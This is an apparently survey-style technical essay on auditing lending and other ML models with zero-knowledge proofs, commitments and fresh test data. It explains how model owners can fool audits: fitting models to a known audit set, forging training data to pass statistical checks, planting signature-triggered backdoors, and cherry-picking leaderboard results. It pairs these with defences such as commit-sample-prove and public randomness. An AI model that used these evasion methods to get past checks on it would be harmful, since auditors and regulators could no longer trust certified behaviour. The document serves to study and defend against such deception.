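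These are worst cases, because an owner cannot so easily change a real model's decisions person by person. When Verma and colleagues restricted the owner to logistic regression on COMPAS, the owner could barely widen the gap once the auditor checked more than about 50 records. Their neural networks also stayed below the theoretical limits. The analysis covers a single audit with no monitoring afterwards.

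### What a proof stops

A lender that commits to its weights and proves the metric on the auditor's data cannot falsify even two answers out of 400, so the auditor needs no canaries. Proofs of inference and OATH's spot checks also make it risky for the lender to replace the model after the audit. Verma and colleagues' bound assumes no such checks.

These proofs require the owner's cooperation, and according to the two-source paper, regulation does not currently support them. Until it does, comparing the owner's answers with what customers see is probably the best available defence against false answers.

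A proof doesn't prevent the lender from choosing a favorable sample, because it is equally valid for 2,000 carefully selected decisions and 2,000 random ones. Committing to the sample doesn't help if the lender has already selected it. The lender should instead commit to its entire record of decisions, checked against customers' hashes as in OATH, and then either prove the gap on all of them or let the auditor draw the sample. Even a representative sample is of limited use if the lender saw it early enough to fit its model to it.

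All of these defences rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies audits by several parties in which one of the auditors acts for the company. A proof that anyone can check would prevent such an auditor from certifying a false result, but the auditor could still help the company by choosing a sample that makes the model look better than it is.

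## Committing to the model before the test data is drawn

In a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Luck and colleagues showed that an owner who knows the audit set in advance can build models that are more than 99% accurate on it but less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. The owner could then commit to one of these models and prove the higher figure with a valid zero-knowledge proof.

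On a yes-or-no question, 30% is worse than flipping a coin, so no lender would want such a model, but the result shows how far apart the two scores can be. Luck and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which an insurer saves money by denying claims, using US employment data as a stand-in for claims. On the audit set, the most dishonest models were almost perfectly accurate and had a normal denial rate. On other data, they denied almost everyone, and their accuracy fell to about 60%. They also faked fairness, with a demographic parity gap close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on other data.

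The evidence is strongest for decision trees, where Luck and colleagues have a proof as well as experiments. The deception also worked on XGBoost models. Neural networks are harder to control. In ten runs on the employment data, they averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other data. Luck and colleagues call this result preliminary, but a 19-point difference would get many bad models through an audit.

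They also report that an owner can deceive the audit while knowing only part of the audit set, but the deception must be smaller because the rest of the set is still fresh data. Suppose a lender knows a tenth of the records and its model gets all of those right. To score 95% overall, the model must still get about 94% of the others right.

Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* that an owner could build an unfair model that memorises a public test set and behaves fairly only on that set. Test data can also end up in training without fraud. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested.

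### Why valid proofs do not prevent this

Soundness doesn't help, because the owner is proving a true claim. Proofs of inference don't help either, because the owner can serve exactly the model it certified.

An auditor could also demand a proof of correct training, as in ZkAudit, but the owner chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues' decision trees were trained with an unmodified algorithm, so they would pass this check too.

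ZkAudit's count of audit records in the training data would catch an owner who had copied them in unchanged, but it would miss altered copies. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) mentions the same problem with text, where rephrased test questions pass checks for shared strings of words.

The auditor could instead ask for proof that the training data resembles the population. Earlier researchers have built private versions of statistical tests for this purpose. But the auditor doesn't have the whole population, so it has to compare the training data with a sample. The obvious sample is the audit set, and an owner that has seen the audit set can choose training data to match it.

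Luck and colleagues prove that forged training data can pass any comparison based on a statistic with two properties:

- The auditor could calculate it approximately from a chart of what share of the records falls into each range.
- Adding one more record barely changes it.

Averages and standard deviations have both properties. Forged data can therefore always pass Welch's t-test, a standard check of whether two samples come from populations with the same average. In the experiments, the forged data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did. In one comparison of people's ages, the test statistic averaged 0.003 for forged data and 0.65 for honest data, where 0 means identical averages. An auditor might find such a close match suspicious, but the owner could make the match less close, which would somewhat increase the risk of failing the audit.

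The proof doesn't cover every possible test, though Luck and colleagues doubt that other tests would work better. Auditors should instead draw the test data after the developer has committed to the model, because then they don't need to detect forged data.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues went through nine published schemes, checking mainly whether the owner has to commit before it sees the audit data. They found six at least partly vulnerable. The nine include three that work quite differently from one another:

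- ezDPS, published by Wang and Hoang in 2023, proves the accuracy of a classifier together with the steps that prepare its data.
- Confidential-DPproof, published by Shamsabadi and colleagues in 2024, proves that the owner trained its model with differential privacy. This method adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data.
- Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, have the company generate artificial records from its own data and give them to the auditor with the model's decisions.

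| Scheme | What it certifies | Vulnerable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy of decision trees | Partly | The timing is open, and the audit set may be public |
| zkCNN | Accuracy of image classifiers | Partly | The same |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | Partly | The same |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Group fairness | Yes | The owner supplies the training data on which the proof relies |
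| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy of the training data | Yes | The same |
| P2NIA | Group fairness | Yes | The owner supplies the test records and the decisions |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy of neural networks | No | The owner commits before it sees the test set |
| OATH | Group fairness | No | The audit also covers real customers' queries |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | No | Each certificate concerns one customer, so there is no test set |

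P2NIA has the most obvious weakness. It contains no proof that the decisions came from the model, so the company could invent fair ones. Adding such proofs would not be enough, because the company would still know the test records before it committed to a model.

Confidential-DPproof is a special case because an owner can cheat without knowing any audit set. The proof shows that the owner ran the training algorithm correctly, but the privacy guarantee also depends on assumptions about the training data that outsiders can't check.

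Counting the first three schemes as vulnerable is a little harsh, because their papers don't say when the owner sees the audit set, and an auditor who used them with fresh data would be safe from this deception. Luck and colleagues stress that they haven't broken anyone's cryptography, and the proofs do establish what their designers claimed. The three schemes that avoid the problem still have no formal guarantee beyond the records they check.

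### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy is a protocol that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove:

1. The lender commits to its model and sends the commitment $c$ to the regulator.
2. The regulator draws the audit set $S$ at random from the population and sends it to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the model in $c$ meets the threshold on $S$.
4. The regulator accepts or rejects the model in $c$.

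In the insecure version, the commitment to the model comes after the test data is drawn. Kang and colleagues' protocol already used the secure order in 2022, but Luck and colleagues add a definition of what it should achieve and a proof that it does.

The commitment has to cover everything that affects the decision. If it left out the approval cut-off, for example, the lender could wait for the audit set and then pick whichever cut-off gave the best result.

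The protocol works with any standard commitment scheme and proof system, so zkCNN, ezDPS, and Zhang and colleagues' proofs for decision trees can all serve as the third step. Confidential-PROFITT would need more analysis because it also checks fairness at each comparison inside the tree. The protocol can't repair Confidential-DPproof, because that method certifies training on data that has to come from the owner. For that case, Luck and colleagues suggest having people sign their own records so that the owner could prove that each record came from a different person, but they have not worked out how to do this efficiently.

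### The formal requirement

Ordinary soundness covers only a model's error on the audit set, but Luck and colleagues want a guarantee about its true error. A finite sample never measures this exactly, so the definition needs some slack, written $\delta$. For a target error rate $t$, it uses three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{what the regulator wants:} \quad & \mathrm{err}(w) \leq t \\
\text{what the lender proves:} \quad & \mathrm{err}(w, S) \leq t + \delta \\
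\text{what the regulator may conclude:} \quad & \mathrm{err}(w) \leq t + 2\delta
\end{aligned}$$

If the target error is 5% and the slack is one percentage point, the regulator accepts any measured error up to 6%. With a large enough audit set, a model whose true error is 5% or less will almost always pass, and one whose true error is above 7% will almost always fail. A model between 5% and 7% could pass or fail.

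Luck and colleagues call the new requirement relaxed knowledge soundness. Roughly, a lender that passes the audit must hold a model that opens $c$ and meets the third condition, except with a small probability. The requirement does not restrict how the lender got the model, so the guarantee is the same even if the lender trained it on forged data or set the weights by hand.

For demographic parity, the slack is twice as large because both groups' approval rates in the sample can differ from their true rates. The lender proves a gap of at most $t + 2\delta$, and the regulator may conclude that the true gap is at most $t + 4\delta$.

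### Why the order matters

Suppose first that only one model can open $c$. That model is already fixed when the regulator draws the audit set, so the audit set is a random sample independent of the model. A model that is wrong about 30% of all applicants has almost no chance of getting 95 out of 100 random ones right. This reasoning fails if the lender sees the audit set before committing, because the lender can then look for a model that does well on those 100 people.

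With a hash commitment, however, many models could in principle open the same $c$. A cheating lender might hope to commit, wait for the audit set, and then prove its claim with whichever of these models scores best on it.

Luck and colleagues rule this out with a thought experiment that is common in cryptography. Imagine that the lender passes the audit. Now rewind it to the moment just after it committed, give it a new random audit set $S'$, and repeat this until it passes again. Knowledge soundness means that there is a feasible procedure for extracting the model that the lender used in each successful run. There are two possibilities:

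- The two models differ. The lender then has two ways to open $c$, which the binding property makes infeasible.
- The two models are the same. The model was then fixed before anyone drew $S'$, so $S'$ is an independent test of it, and a bad model would almost certainly fail.

Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the commitment, the lender's chance of passing with a bad model is at most the proof system's error plus the chance that a bad model happens to pass on a random sample. The procedure needs at most two extractions on average, which matters because binding rules out only what a lender could feasibly compute.

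### An audit set is good for one use

The lender learns the audit set during the proof, so if the regulator reused those records to audit the lender's next model, the lender would know the test in advance. Luck and colleagues see three ways to avoid this. The regulator can collect fresh data for every audit, hide the data from the lender with secure computation, or audit real customers' queries, as OATH does.

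When fresh data is too expensive, Segal and colleagues suggest instead testing the model on randomly altered versions of known records. This works only if fair and unfair models respond differently to the alterations, which they support with experiments but do not prove. The alterations must also be thorough, because if only a few pixels of each image change, a model can ignore them and recognise the image from the rest.

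In practice, evaluators often rely on promises instead. *Double Blind Evals* describes how an evaluator who tests a model through its owner's interface shows the owner every test question. Contracts and no-logging rules are supposed to keep the questions out of later training, but they may not prevent accidental leaks.

### Tossing coins for the audit set

In commit-sample-prove, the regulator alone draws the audit set, and Luck and colleagues assume that it follows the rules. A dishonest regulator could pick the hardest applicants to make a good model fail, or the easiest to help a bad one pass. The lender couldn't tell from the list of applicants whether the draw had been random.

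AudiFair, a system that Masserova and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is designed to prevent this. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, which lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number together. Three of AudiFair's five authors also worked on the paper by Luck and colleagues.

A textbook version of coin tossing shows how this works. Suppose there is a pool of 100,000 applicants, numbered from 0 to 99,999, and the lender has already committed to its model:

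1. The lender picks a random number $a$ from 0 to 99,999 and commits to it.
2. The regulator replies with its own random number $b$ from the same range.
3. The lender opens its commitment and reveals $a$.
4. Both sides compute $(a + b) \bmod 100{,}000$ and test the applicant with that number.

With $a$ = 61,200 and $b$ = 75,300, the sum is 136,500, so they test applicant 36,500. The regulator cannot choose $b$ to get a particular applicant because the commitment hides $a$, and the lender cannot change $a$ after seeing $b$ because the commitment is binding. The result is random if at least one side picked its number at random.

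To select a whole audit set, the two sides can produce one long random number this way and feed it into a public sampling program. Both can rerun the program to check that it selects the same people. The lender could still refuse to reveal $a$ if it didn't like the result, so the regulator should count a refusal as a failed audit.

With AudiFair, the whole audit happens before deployment and needs no real customers. In one test, an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth three classified 10,000 samples with 10 features each. Generating the proof took 42 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per sample, and verifying it took 2 seconds. A lender's model would probably have more features and deeper trees, but at this speed the audit could easily handle both.

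OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, takes far longer, even for a simpler model, because it also checks records of real customers' queries. A regulator could reasonably require AudiFair before deployment and OATH afterwards.

### A public source of randomness

Coin tossing protects the lender and the regulator from each other, but it doesn't protect anyone else if the two collude. They can agree on $a$ and $b$ before the lender builds its model, and the record of the coin toss will look normal.

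A public randomness beacon solves this part of the problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* uses drand, a network that publishes a random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value before its scheduled time, anyone can verify it afterwards, and each round has only one valid value.

The paper's main example is a private AI benchmark whose owner wants to let outsiders inspect a sample of the questions. If the owner picked the sample, it could show only the good questions. The owner therefore commits to all the questions first, and the beacon's next value determines which ones it must reveal. Servers run by independent operators record when the commitment arrived and sign a receipt. Without this record, the owner could wait for the beacon's value, prepare a suitable set of questions, and pretend to have committed earlier.

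The same method would work for a lending audit. The lender would send the servers a commitment to its model, and a later value from the beacon would select the applicants. Even a regulator that wanted to help the lender couldn't tell it in advance which applicants would be selected.

### Where the applicants come from

The commit-sample-prove guarantee covers only the pool of records from which the regulator draws the sample. If the regulator draws from the 45,222 records of the public Adult dataset, the lender can fit its model to all of them beforehand and pass on any sample, however late and randomly the regulator draws it. The guarantee would still hold, because the model would be accurate on Adult. So the pool must be either unknown to the lender or too large for the model to fit.

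Generating artificial applicants from the random number gives a practically unlimited pool, and a lender cannot memorise applicants who don't exist yet. But someone has to build the generator from real data, and groups missing from that data will also be missing from the audit. If the artificial applicants differ recognisably from real ones, a model could also treat only the artificial ones fairly, much like the cars in South and colleagues' Volkswagen scenario.

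In P2NIA, the company runs the generator on its own data, which is the worst arrangement for an auditor who doesn't trust the company. An independent body should run the generator instead and regularly compare its output with data on real applicants. Coin tossing cannot replace this comparison, because it shows only that nobody manipulated the draw.

### Where the labels come from

An auditor can measure demographic parity without labels, but measuring accuracy or equalized odds requires repayment records, which a lender has only for people it approved. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, study audits in which the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing.

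Even a perfectly random draw can't test a model on people who are missing from the pool. Suppose a lender has only approved people who earn more than 30,000. Its pool of past borrowers contains nobody who earns less, so a new model could be wrong about everyone in that group and its audit score would not change.

Das and colleagues assume an auditor can buy the missing outcomes, at a cost that includes credit assessment and loan processing. A regulator would have to pay someone to lend to people the lender would have refused, which is expensive but is the most direct way to find out whether those people would have repaid.

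Whoever holds the repayment records should also commit to them before the audit set is drawn, so that a lender cannot relabel defaults after seeing the set.

### When the auditor helps the owner

A regulator that wants a lender to pass can show the lender the pool of applicants before the lender commits to a model. No proof would reveal this, and a beacon doesn't prevent it, because the beacon hides only which applicants will be chosen from the pool. Segal and colleagues' framework also relies on a trusted regulator, but it allows for several, so customers can choose one they trust or test the model themselves.

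The pool could also come from several bodies, each keeping its part secret from the others until the lender has committed. If one of five equal contributors leaked its part, the lender would know only about a fifth of the audit set.

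## What a proved score says after one audit and after many

Even if a regulator draws applicants at random, it tests only a sample, so the score a lender proves will differ somewhat from the model's true score. For example, the regulator may want the lender's model to be wrong about at most 10% of applicants. After the lender commits to its model, the regulator draws 10,000 fresh applicants whose outcomes it knows. The lender then proves that the model is wrong about at most 12% of them.

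### The margin on an accuracy score

Let $p$ be the model's true error rate and $\hat p$ its error rate on the $n$ audited applicants. For applicant $i$, let $X_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that $\hat p$ is the average of the $X_i$. Then for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\Pr[\hat p - p \geq \delta] \ \leq\ e^{-\lambda n\delta}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (X_i-p)}\big]\Big)^{n} \ \leq\ e^{-\lambda n\delta + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

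The left inequality is Markov's, which limits how often a positive quantity can be many times its own average. The right one is a standard lemma of Hoeffding's for quantities between 0 and 1. The last expression is smallest at $\lambda = 4\delta$, where it equals $e^{-2n\delta^2}$. Scores that are too low obey the same bound, so

$$\Pr[\,|\hat p - p| > \delta\,] \ \leq\ 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 applicants and a margin of two percentage points, $2n\delta^2$ is 8 and the bound on the chance of a wrong verdict is about 0.0007. The bound is the same with 40,000 applicants and a margin of one point. Luck and colleagues recommend these two settings because both keep that chance below 0.001.

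Luck and colleagues' definition includes some slack, which is two points in this example. Without it, a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% would fail the audit about half the time. With it, a pass guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 14%. If that is too high, the regulator can lower the pass mark to 8%, so that a pass guarantees a true error rate of at most 10%. But a lender would then need a model with a true error rate of 6% to be nearly certain of passing. With either pass mark, there is a four-point range of true error rates in which a model could pass or fail, and only more data narrows that range.

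Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. A normal approximation gives about 3,000 applicants as enough to tell 10% from 14% in this audit with the same confidence. Proving time grows with the number of records, so a regulator that calculates the margin more exactly could save the lender more than half of the proving time.

### The smaller group sets the fairness margin

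For the demographic parity gap, the regulator compares two averages, each with its own sampling error. Each of the $n_A$ people in group A counts for $1/n_A$ of the result, and each of the $n_B$ people in group B for $1/n_B$. The general form of Hoeffding's bound uses the sum of the squares of these weights, which is $1/n_A + 1/n_B$:

$$\Pr[\,|\widehat{\mathrm{gap}} - \mathrm{gap}| > \epsilon\,] \ \leq\ 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2\epsilon^2}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}\right).$$

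The table shows the margin at 99.9% confidence. The last two columns are for a regulator that wants a gap of at most 10 points and again adds one margin to protect honest lenders.

| Men | Women | Margin | Largest measured gap that passes | Gap that a pass guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 3.9 points | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 6.5 points | 16.5 | 23.0 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 19.6 points | 29.6 | 49.2 |
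| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6.2 points | 16.2 | 22.3 |

Adding 991,000 men to the second row reduces the margin by only 0.3 points. The regulator should therefore draw equal numbers from both groups instead of taking applicants as they come. If one applicant in ten is a woman, finding 5,000 women takes a pool of about 50,000 people, but the lender must run the proof on only 10,000 of them. To measure the overall error rate on the same set, the regulator has to weight the men's and women's error rates by each group's share of applicants. Drawing equal numbers raises the 99.9% margin on accuracy from about 2 points to 2.5, which seems worthwhile.

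### Errors outside the margin

Hoeffding's bound covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the recorded outcomes are right, and in the worked audit even a few wrong ones matter. If 3% of the outcomes are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 10% will appear to be wrong about

$$0.97 \times 10\% + 0.03 \times 90\% = 12.4\%$$

of applicants, and will probably fail. Wrong outcomes can also help the lender. If its model learned from the same faulty records, it may reproduce their mistakes and look up to 3 points better than it is, so a pass would guarantee only 17%. A larger audit set doesn't help, because it will contain the same share of wrong outcomes.

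Averages also hide errors in small groups. If a model is wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, its overall error rate rises by at most one point, which is well inside the margin. The regulator could ask for a separate score for that group, but it would have only about 100 people from it, so the margin would be almost 20 points. A group that makes up one in 10,000 applicants has a 37% chance of not appearing in the audit set at all. Anyone worried about a particular small group has to name it before the draw and collect extra records for it.

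The population can also change after the audit. If a tenth of next year's applicants are of a new kind and the model errs on 40% of them, an error rate of 10% rises to 13%. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews a case in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, largely because the new photographs differed from the old ones. Scores shifted this much even though the researchers were trying to repeat the original tests. A year of ordinary business can shift them as much, so an accuracy certificate should have an expiry date.

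A lender can also hide behaviour that no random sample would reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input, such as the last digits of the amounts on a loan application, form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the decision its builder wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so the auditor would have to forge a signature to find one.

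A certificate for this model would still be correct, since ordinary applicants get the certified accuracy, but an insider could sell guaranteed approvals. A large neural network has room for a signature check, though a small decision tree probably doesn't. For certain models that learn from randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that cannot be detected by someone who has the weights and the training data. The builder follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its randomness, so that randomness should come from a public source, as it does in ZkAudit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

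### The best of 20 models

The margins so far are for a single audit, and they become too small if the lender can try repeatedly and show only its best result. Say that a lender has 20 models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 1,000 applicants. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000} \approx 1.26 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the top-scoring model of the 20 will score about 82.4%, or 2.4 points too high, although it is no better than the others. If the pass mark were 82%, each model would have about a 6% chance of passing, but there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. With 10,000 applicants, the top score would be only about 0.7 points too high.

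This calculation assumes that the models make independent errors. Models tested on the same people usually make many of the same errors, which makes the best score less inflated. Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, consider this one reason why reused tests stay reliable. But if every attempt gets a fresh audit set, the score changes by chance each time, so a lender can resubmit one unchanged model until it passes.

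### What a pass or a fail gives away

A proved score becomes even less reliable when the lender learns from each result before building the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on competitions that report exact scores. The attacker knows nothing about the right answers and submits random guesses, then keeps every submission that scores above 50% and combines these by majority vote. Each one agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers produce a final entry that scores about 61% on those answers but would still score 50% on new data.

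A verdict of pass or fail gives away much less than a score. To see how much, let the regulator keep one hidden set of applicants for 20 audits and tell the lender only whether each model passed. The lender's first model does not depend on the set. Its second can depend on one verdict, so there are two possibilities for it, and there are four for the third. Over 20 audits, the lender's strategy can lead to at most

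$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{19} = 2^{20} - 1$$

different models. All of them are fixed before the regulator draws the set, even though most will never be built. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies to each, and the chance that any of them has a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep this sum below 0.001, the regulator needs

$$2 \cdot 2^{20} \cdot e^{-2n\delta^2} \leq 0.001, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 2000 + 20 \ln 2}{2\delta^2}.$$

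For $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 27,000 applicants. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that $k$ bits of earlier answers multiply the chance of error by at most $2^k$.

The same counting gives the size of the audit set under other rules, again with a margin of 2 points and a 0.1% chance of any misleading score:

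| Rule | Possible models | Applicants needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One audit | 1 | 9,500 |
| 20 audits, all models chosen in advance | 20 | 13,200 |
| Up to 20 audits, ending with the first pass | 20 | 13,200 |
| Up to 20 audits, ending with the third failure | 1,350 | 18,500 |
| 20 audits with a pass or fail each time | about 1 million | 26,800 |
| 20 audits with the exact score each time | more than $10^{100}$ | 310,000 |

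Before each attempt, a lender that stops at its first pass has learned only that the earlier ones failed, so only 20 models are possible. The rule about the third failure is an instance of SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues that limits how often the less common answer can occur. Exact scores reveal so much that, by this argument, the regulator would do better to collect 20 separate sets of 13,200 applicants, or 264,000 in all.

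These savings require hiding the applicants' records from the lender, which sees every record in the zero-knowledge audits described so far. To reuse a set of applicants, a regulator therefore needs secure computation or an enclave.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method that answers with numbers instead of verdicts. They call it Thresholdout, and it protects a holdout set, meaning data that an analyst keeps apart for testing. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout set only through the following procedure:

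1. The analyst submits a model or any other quantity to check.
2. The program computes its average on the training data and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
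5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single record, so the analyst cannot fit a model to the details of the holdout set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as few of them draw on the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no real pattern. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. With an ordinary holdout set, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although nothing can beat 50% on such data. Thresholdout prevented this, and its estimates stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

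But the formal guarantee requires huge datasets. Answering 20 questions at a margin of 2 points and a budget of one would take about 43 million holdout records with the constants in the published theorem. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and noted that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. For a few dozen audits, a regulator is better off with pass-or-fail verdicts.

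### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is for public rankings. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds the new score to the nearest step. If the best reported error rate is 12% and the step is one percentage point, the Ladder reports 12% for a model with an error rate of 11.4%, just as it would for one with 30%. For a model with 10.8%, it reports 11%.

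Each improvement lowers the reported error by about a step, so the number of improvements is limited. This keeps the record of all the answers short, so the counting argument applies. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test records, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. When a competition reports every score, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets the step size automatically, using 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The ranking hardly changed, so the protection seems to do honest participants little harm.

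The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample size proportional to the number of accounts. A lender with ten subsidiaries could use them as separate accounts unless the regulator treated them as one applicant.

It's also weaker when a test measures several things at once, as in a lending audit that covers accuracy and fairness by sex, race and age. A model that isn't the best overall can still set a record on some combination of measures, which means many more submissions get an informative answer. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, in the worst case, the sample size needed grows exponentially with the number of measures until it reaches the size needed to answer every question.

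They also attacked four collections of tests for language models, each with five to ten tasks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it falsely took first place in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any regulator would allow. Still, giving one verdict on all the measures together would be sensible, but an honest lender wouldn't learn from it which measure it had failed.

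### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the separate ranking for image tasks.

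Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, measured the benefit by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A simulation suggested greater gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

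LMArena, the Arena's operator, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. It puts the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It also denies favouring any provider, because all of them may test several versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in the Arena's defence, adds that the simulation mixes up chance with real differences in quality between versions. It argues that tests are meant to find the best version, so only the part of the advantage that comes from chance is misleading.

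That distinction is correct, and it applies to lenders too. A regulator should be glad if a lender tries 20 models and submits the one that is really the best. But overlapping margins don't refute Singh and colleagues, because the highest of several scores tends to be too high even when they differ only by chance. The copies' margins of roughly 20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average if nobody collected new votes for it.

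The Arena's remedy is to collect new votes. Under the policy it published in April (Arena, 2026), a score from before a model's release remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and the Arena publishes the result. But providers can still withdraw unreleased models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, so the public sees which version won but not how many lost.

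The ranked model can also differ from the one people get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have been clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it ranked had been customised to optimise for human preference. If Meta had committed to the tested weights, anyone with the released weights could have asked it to open the commitment and compare the two sets of weights.

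### How much reuse has hurt

In ordinary research, reusing test data has caused less overfitting than the theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) cites a study that compared scores from about 100 Kaggle competitions with results on fresh data from the same source and found little sign of overfitting. Researchers have published hundreds of results on ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images, but *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) reports that the best models still did well on newly collected images.

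To test the effect directly, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five datasets. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, from 30 candidates, once by the score on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, and once by the score on the test data itself. Choosing on the test data inflated scores on every dataset, but usually by less than the scores varied between repeated runs. On the two image datasets, both methods led to the same score in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of runs. Methods that combine many decision trees were among the most robust, which is encouraging for lending.

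There are several explanations besides the similarity of models. Overfitting is harder when a test has many possible answers, as ImageNet does with its 1,000 categories. Researchers also tend to respond only to clear improvements, which Blum and Hardt suggest amounts to following the Ladder without knowing it. Arora and Zhang argue that a model can't have overfitted much if an expert who has never seen the test results could rebuild it from a short description.

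This should give a regulator only limited comfort. Loan decisions have only two possible answers, so they lack the protection that many categories provide. Preserved rankings help researchers who want to know which model is better, but a regulator compares a score with a fixed pass mark, so inflation matters even if it affects every lender equally. Most importantly, the people in these studies were tuning models in good faith, unlike the owners in the experiments by Luck and colleagues, who build models to deceive.

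### Fresh data, few attempts and a public register

Every attempt needs a fresh audit set, but the old sets are still useful. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organisers of repeated competitions to keep several test sets and reuse each one as validation data after its round. A regulator could likewise publish used audit sets, with personal details removed, so that lenders can develop better models.

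Fresh data leaves only the luck of repeated attempts, and its effect is surprisingly small when the audit sets are large. If a lender makes $k$ attempts, each on a new set of $n$ applicants, the margin at 99.9% confidence is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2000\,k)}{2n}}.$$

| Attempts | Margin with 10,000 applicants | Margin with 1,000 applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 points | 6.2 points |
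| 20 | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |

Even a million attempts on fresh sets of 10,000 would do less damage than a single attempt on a set the lender already knew. Limits on attempts matter more when the audit set is small or a fairness test involves a small minority. A strict limit wouldn't hurt honest lenders much, since a model that meets the regulator's target has less than a 0.1% chance of failing the accuracy test in the worked audit. Singh and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Another option is to test the best-scoring version once more on fresh data, as the Arena now does, and count only that result.

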